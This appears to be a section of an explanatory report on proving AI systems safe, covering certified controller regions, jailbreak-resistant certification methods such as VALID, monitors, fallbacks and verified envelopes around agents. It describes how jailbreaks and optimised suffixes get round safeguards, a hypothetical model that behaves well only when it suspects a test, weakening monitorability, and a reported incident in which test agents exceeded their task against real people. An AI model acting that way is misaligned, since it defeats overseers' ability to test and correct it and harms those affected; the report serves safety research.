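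The third test used a car that drives around an obstacle. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible one after three steps. ReachECO made the controller provably safe in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the simulated runs almost never visited. These changes may have removed rare failures, or the failures may have existed only in the analysis's over-approximation. An engineer would probably accept 39 unnecessary changes to get a proof.

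All three tasks have few state variables, and the patches work only for controllers made of cells. The search also requires a lot of computation if the harmful decision comes many steps before the failure. No repair can help in states from which every command leads to a collision, so an operating rule has to keep the system from starting there.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) instead uses failed proofs to retrain its controllers, which are decision trees. When the verifier finds a violation, the method traces it back to earlier states and starts half of the new training runs there, so that the controller is trained on the situations in which it fails. It then verifies the new tree.

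In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. Two rounds of retraining with the counterexamples achieved as much as ten without them. On a task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a controller proved to reach the goal within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. Reward was a poor predictor of safety. One pole-balancing controller with nearly the highest possible reward was provably safe for only 27 steps.

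Retraining can make a controller worse, so König and colleagues replace the old pole-balancing tree only if the new one is verified for at least as many steps. Changing the controller also invalidates any region certified for the old one. After retraining, the engineer has to recompute the whole region, but after a local repair, the engineer only has to recheck the runs that pass through changed cells. A switching rule based only on the plant and the fallback remains valid in both cases.

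## Whether certified regions can limit the deployment of general AI systems

Each controller described so far has one task, such as braking or avoiding another aircraft. A *language model* is a network that replies to a text, called the *prompt*, by producing one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. People use the same model to write software, ask about symptoms and translate letters. A language model that can also run programs, send messages or browse the internet is an *agent*. To confine such a system to conditions in which someone has proved it safe, a developer would need the same five things as the engineer of the idealised braking car:

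| Requirement | Braking car |
|---|---|
| A few measurable variables in which a box means something | distance and speed |
| A safety requirement that a computer can check | the car stops before the distance reaches zero |
| A model of what follows from each output | the equations of motion |
| A monitor that recognises the boundary | a range sensor, a speedometer and a switching rule |
| A safe fallback | full braking |

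### Prompts as a domain

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^100, or about 10^470, prompts of 100 tokens. That number alone doesn't rule out certification, because the braking car has infinitely many possible states and one proof can still cover a whole box of them. This works because nearby states are alike. At the same speed, a car 20.1 metres from the obstacle behaves almost like one at 20 metres. Tokens are numbered too, but tokens 1,000 to 2,000 are an arbitrary collection of words. Replacing one word of a prompt, such as "prevent" with "cause", can reverse the request.

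Inside the network, each token becomes a list of numbers, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar lists. A verifier can work with boxes of these lists. But Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers per token. A 100-token prompt then has 409,600 variables, and halving the range of each one once would give 2^409,600 boxes. Most points in such a box don't correspond to any text.

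Verification tools can only handle models far smaller than general AI systems. The transformers in the 2026 VNN-COMP had two or three layers, while Llama-3-8B has 32. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues list only one entry for transformers, which covers single decisions and can't be applied directly to trained controllers.

A developer could instead describe prompts by a few summary variables, such as language, topic and length. These are easier to measure, but they do not determine whether the answer is safe. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, describe a health chatbot that refuses a request for help with tax fraud but offers a five-point plan when a string of odd characters follows the same request. An input that gets round a model's safety rules is called a *jailbreak*. The two prompts have the same topic and language and almost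 the same length, so nearly any box in these variables that contains the refused prompt also contains the jailbreak.

### Defining harm and predicting it

Some requirements for a language model are easy to check, for example that its answer is valid code or doesn't contain a customer's account number. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a harder one, "never give harmful advice", which is difficult to check because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world. One could require instead that the model never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but beliefs are difficult to read reliably out of a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

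Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete description of everything humans might want). A rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets, like many written policies for chatbots, is at level 2. A formal rule for one limited property, such as the braking requirement, is at level 3. Governments haven't settled what a general rule should contain. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in AI regulation, and the first is the need to define the harms and acceptable risks.

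Even with a perfect definition, a verifier needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of what happens after each output. Without one, it can check only open-loop properties. The car's world model is two lines of arithmetic, but a chatbot's would have to describe what a person does after reading its answer.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for every behaviour in the set. This works for the driver of the car in front, who may brake at any moment but only up to a known rate. But someone who reads an AI system's answer could do almost anything with it. Hardly any useful answer to a chemistry question can be proved harmless unless the set leaves out some of what readers could do, and then the proof depends on a guess that they won't do those things.

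A proof can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a requirement proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but about 37% for 1,000. An agent that takes 1,000 steps would need an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 for a 99% guarantee. Somebody would also have to establish that rate for a world where some people try to mislead the agent.

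Accurate predictions on average would not be enough. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that errors in a learned world model can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse, and cites early work in which the error of the simplified model can be measured. This would help with the calculation above, but it is still a research proposal.

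### Monitors and fallbacks

The car's monitor compares two measurements with a formula, but an agent's monitor has to judge from text and actions whether the agent is doing something it shouldn't. Developers now commonly use a second language model to make this judgment by reading the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

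Monitors may also be getting less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) uses AISI's pre-release tests of new models to track the properties that make agents easy to monitor. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

Adding monitors protects less against an attacker than their separate failure rates suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two safeguards each fail once in *n* cases, independently, both fail together only once in *n*² cases. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful requests would then jointly miss 0.01%. But an attacker looks for requests that get past both filters, so their failures are no longer independent.

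A chatbot can fall back on declining to answer, which is usually safe, though not for someone who asks what to do about a poisoning. For an agent, stopping can itself cause harm, for example halfway through moving a database, and it does not undo what the agent has already done. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026), which could prevent further incidents but could not undo the one that had happened.

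Full braking keeps the car safe because the stopping distance is known and the monitor can switch to braking early enough. For an agent on the open internet, nobody can calculate how many steps ahead a monitor would have to intervene to prevent harm.

### Certificates for language models

Researchers have nevertheless proved some guarantees for language models. An early method by Kumar and colleagues (2024) certifies regions of prompts using a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. Before the model answers, the system deletes tokens from the prompt in every permitted way and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any shortened version as harmful. If the filter recognises a harmful request, the system therefore also catches every version of that request with up to a chosen number of added tokens.

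The number of checks depends on where the extra tokens can be. If an attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, the system needs 21 checks. If up to three extra tokens can be anywhere in a 100-token prompt, it needs 166,751. The guarantee doesn't cover a harmful request that has been reworded, or one that the filter doesn't detect even without the extra tokens.

Emde and colleagues avoid the problem of dividing up the prompts by certifying *outputs*. For a given answer *y*, they limit the probability that the system produces it in reply to any prompt whatsoever. If *M*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the system replies to prompt *x* with *y*, the certificate is

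*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ ε for every *x*.

Their method, VALID, combines a capable general model *L* with a much smaller *guide* *G*, trained only on text about the permitted topic. The guide never sees the prompt. The system works as follows:

1. Let *L* write an answer *y* of *N* tokens.
2. Compute the probability of *y* under *L*, given the prompt, and under *G*.
3. If log₂(*L*(*y*|*x*)/*G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*, return the answer. The number *k* sets how far the two models may differ per token.
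4. Otherwise try again, up to *T* times in all, and then decline to answer.

An answer can pass only if *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*), and it has at most *T* chances to appear. The system's probability of giving it is therefore at most

*T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*).

The prompt does not occur in this bound, so the bound covers all 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens and all longer ones.

Emde and colleagues give an example with made-up probabilities. *L* assigns each token of an answer a probability of 0.1. *G* assigns 0.05 per token if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it is not. For an answer of ten tokens, with *k* = 2 and *T* = 1, this gives:

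| | On topic | Off topic |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of *L* to *G* per token (limit: 4) | 2 | 10 |
| Does the answer pass? | yes | no |
| Probability under *L* alone, for this prompt | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Upper bound for the whole system, for any prompt | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁴ |

The bound for the off-topic answer isn't zero because *L* may assign a lower probability to the same answer after another prompt, and the answer can then pass.

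They tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical test, *L* was Llama-3-8B, and *G* had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The off-topic answers came from a set of questions on subjects such as geography. When *k* was set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers, at least 95% of the off-topic answers in each test had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical test, the median bound was about 10²⁴ times lower than the probability that *L* alone gave the same answer after an ordinary prompt.

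A developer would rather have one limit for every forbidden answer. Emde and colleagues call this a *domain certificate*, and approximate it by requiring a bound below ε for every answer in a finite sample of off-topic ones. They then measured the score on PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge, counting a question only if the model got it right and VALID accepted the correct answer:

| Limit ε | Score |
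|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

Emde and colleagues suggest that a service handling ten requests per second, or 315 million a year, should aim for a limit ε of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. A limit of 10⁻⁵ would allow any one forbidden answer up to 3,150 times a year, while a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ lowers the score by over a third.

A more serious problem with this calculation is that each bound covers one exact wording, and the same harmful content can be worded in a great many ways. If a billion wordings each have a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bound on the probability of producing at least one of them is 10%. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds over all forbidden answers is infeasible.

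The formula also applies to a whole set of answers of the same length if *G*(*y*) is replaced with the guide's total probability for the set. But medical answers were best separated from others at *k* = 5.35, where the factor 2^(*kN*) is about 10^16 for ten tokens. The bound would then be informative only if the guide's total probability for all forbidden ten-token answers were below 10⁻¹⁶, which is far too small to establish by sampling. VALID therefore guarantees that particular off-topic texts are very unlikely, but not that the chatbot will stay on topic.

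An answer can also be on topic but unsafe. The guide evaluates an answer without its question, so a tax chatbot that is allowed to say "Once a year" about tax reports can also say it to someone who asks how often to shower. Emde and colleagues write that in most cases the guide may be unable to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A medical chatbot could then recommend a dangerous dose in acceptable medical language.

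### Sampling prompts

A developer can also define a distribution of prompts, test a random sample and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, as Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) do for questions about a body of knowledge. If every sampled prompt gets a safe answer, the tolerance rule for sampled regions gives an upper bound on the share of unsafe answers for that distribution.

But users don't draw their prompts from the developer's distribution. Suppose a jailbreak consists of 20 particular tokens at the end of a request. A random string of 20 tokens matches it with probability about 10⁻⁹⁴, so random testing will almost certainly never find it. An attacker can find such strings with an optimiser, much as falsification tools find crashes. Emde and colleagues note that one string often works with many different requests and can be passed on to other users.

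Searching for failures works better than random sampling, but it can't establish that none are left. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's developers evaluated it in detail for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, reports progress since then. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, but they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

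Sampling also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A braking controller can distinguish a simulated run from a real one only if the images differ, but a language model may detect that it is being tested. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

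A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. But suppose a model behaved well whenever it suspected a test and failed half the time when it didn't. If it suspected a test in 96% of test cases, testers would see a failure rate of 2%. If it rarely suspected a test in real use, its failure rate there could be close to 50%. More tests of the same kind would make the 2% estimate more precise without revealing the higher rate.

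A proof for all inputs would not have this weakness, because it would cover both the inputs the model classifies as tests and those it classifies as real use. VALID's bounds don't have it either. This is a strong reason to want proofs for general AI systems, even though they are hard to get.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to require safety proofs, or something close to them. They call an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee, which may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. They argue that developers of AI systems above some level of capability should have to demonstrate safety before deployment, as the makers of aircraft and medical devices do. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade,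 but once engineers understood the theory better, failures fell to under 0.4% per decade.

*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a program that turned a network that had learned to add numbers into Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example, but argues that general AI without quantitative safety limits should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

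The main objection is that a proof is about symbols, while harm happens in the world. Engineers can prove that a Mars lander's software follows its design, but not that the landing will succeed. The gap is wider in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification for automated medical research could limit the danger of the molecules it finds, which requires a model that predicts what a new molecule does to a human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, says that such proposals require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since we don't know what much of our own RNA does.

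Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model:

- The world model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee then becomes weaker where less is known.
- If an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough for good models to exist.
- Every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

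The first reply is right, but with realistic uncertainty the guarantee may be too weak to justify deployment, as the calculation for an agent with 1,000 steps shows. The second is the least convincing, because an AI only needs to predict the consequences of one course of action well enough to carry out a harmful plan, while a verifier trying to prove the AI safe has to bound the consequences of everything it might do.

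The third reply is a good reason to write assumptions down, which is useful even when nobody can prove anything from them. But the reply doesn't show that the assumptions for a general chatbot can be made precise enough for a proof.

The Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK funding body, is testing these ideas in a programme called Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". The plan also included training specialised AI systems to produce the models and proofs. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he dropped the training because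 general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary skills.

In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, the current director, Ammann, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA has moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and the programme, which ends in 2027, now focuses first on cybersecurity. The reasons for the change are not evidence that gatekeepers can't work. But the programme has moved towards systems whose behaviour engineers can describe exactly, where the critics also expect proofs to be useful. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but does not see it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

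### What automated proving changes

Finding proofs now takes much less effort. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

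An AI with this ability could also search for Lyapunov functions, barrier functions or arguments that don't require analysing a network, like the one about drag in the braking map. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because a small checking program can confirm the result. Dalrymple adds that such a checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

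As long as some prompt gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the statement "this model never explains how to make a nerve agent" is false, and even a better prover can't prove it. The developer would first have to build a model, or a system around it, for which the statement is true.

A true statement about a large network may also have no proof of manageable length. Mathematicians expect a theorem about prime numbers to follow from some general structure, but a statement about billions of trained parameters may hold only because an enormous number of separate cases happen to turn out well. A proof may then have to check each case. Nobody knows how often this would happen for language models, because nobody has stated general safety precisely enough to try to prove it.

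The main difference between proving a general AI system safe and proving the Riemann hypothesis is that safety has no short, agreed statement, while the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to write down and mathematicians agree on what it means. For example, an agent required never to delete a file outside its own folder could satisfy that requirement, with a valid proof, and still overwrite every file on the computer with blanks. A prover would not detect the mistake, because the proof is correct, so a person has to see that the requirement leaves out what the user cares about.

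Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language models could draft specifications and point out missing assumptions, but they want every draft checked against the system's requirements and its observed behaviour. An engineer can read the whole specification for a braking car in a minute, but a specification of harmless behaviour in general might be too long for anyone to review, even if an AI could write it.

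### Language models inside a verified envelope

These difficulties largely disappear when a language model's commands to a machine pass through a component that checks each one. Zheng and colleagues recommend this design because large models are too big to verify directly and their tasks are too open-ended to specify. They would use the model as a constrained assistant inside a Simplex architecture.

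The formula from the KeYmaera X study of car-following can serve as the check. Because the proof covers commands from any source, a language model could propose the acceleration, and the proof would hold even if someone had jailbroken the model. A slower controller does need more room. With both cars at 30 metres per second and the same braking rates as before, the required distances are:

| Command | Decision every second | Decision every 3 seconds |
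|---|---|---|
| Hold the speed | 95 m | 155 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 152 m | 365 m |

If the model takes three seconds to answer, the fallback will often have to take over in dense traffic. It would be better for the model to choose the route or a target speed and for a faster controller to handle acceleration.

The check also requires the position of the car in front. Using a network to estimate this from camera images brings back all the difficulties of modelling a camera. Zheng and colleagues propose that such a network should output a measure of its certainty and the conditions under which its output is reliable, and return "unknown" when those conditions don't hold. The monitor could then respond to "unknown" by braking.

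The same design works for some software. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills. A separate program allows a payment only if it is at most £50 and the day's total stays at or below £500, and otherwise holds it for a person to approve. This system has all five things from the start of the section:

- the variables are the amount and the day's total;
- the requirement is a loss of at most £500 a day;
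- the world model is the company's ledger;
- the monitor is the program that checks each payment;
- the fallback is to wait.

No prompt can make the agent lose more than £500 in a day, provided the agent has no other way to reach the account. Proving that it has no other way is a task for ordinary software verification, and there is good evidence that this can work. Ammann cites a programme by the US defence research agency DARPA in which seL4, a formally verified operating system core, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

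*ARIA SAGEflex* is a project to build a gatekeeper for AI agents that coordinate flexible electricity use. Grid operators can measure voltages and loads and have good models of how these respond. According to *ARIA SAGEflex*, the industry has not adopted such agents because they lack safety guarantees.

In each of these cases, the certified region limits commands and protects against only one kind of harm. The payment rule doesn't stop the agent from paying a fraudster £50, and it doesn't cover the agent's emails to suppliers. An envelope around a robot arm can prevent collisions, but it can't stop the robot from handing a patient the wrong medicine.

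### Limits in use today

Developers and testers already limit what general AI systems can do. After the incident in its cybersecurity test, AISI tightened the controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests before it resumed most of them. Common kinds of limits differ in how much a computer can enforce without relying on another AI model:

| Limit | Can ordinary software enforce it? | What can still go wrong |
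|---|---|---|
| Tools, such as no internet access or read-only files | yes | harm through the tools that remain |
| Quantities, such as payments or messages per day | yes | harm within the allowance |
| Users, such as vetted customers only | yes for identity, no for intentions | stolen accounts; hostile text in documents that the agent reads |
| Human approval for certain actions | yes, it can wait for approval | the reviewer misunderstands the action |
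| Topics | no, apart from simple word lists | jailbreaks; harmful answers on a permitted topic |

Limits on tools and quantities are the closest to a certified region, because an engineer can prove that the system stays within them. But a certified region also comes with a proof that everything inside it is safe, which these limits lack. A system without internet access can still write faulty code that someone later installs in a hospital. Limits on users and topics are more like an operational design domain. They describe where the developer intends the system to work, and the evidence that it is safe there comes from tests.

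The two approaches also treat undecided cases differently. The operator of the braking car can forbid every state outside the certified region and still use 65% of the domain in the completed map. Almost every prompt to a chatbot is undecided, so the same rule would forbid almost all use. Chatbot developers instead usually permit whatever their tests have not shown to be unsafe, and add restrictions when users or testers find new failures.

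A developer could apply different rules to different actions. An agent could answer questions under the permissive rule and make payments, delete files or command machines under the strict one. Only the weaker safeguards would then protect against harm from text, which may be most of the risk for a general chatbot.
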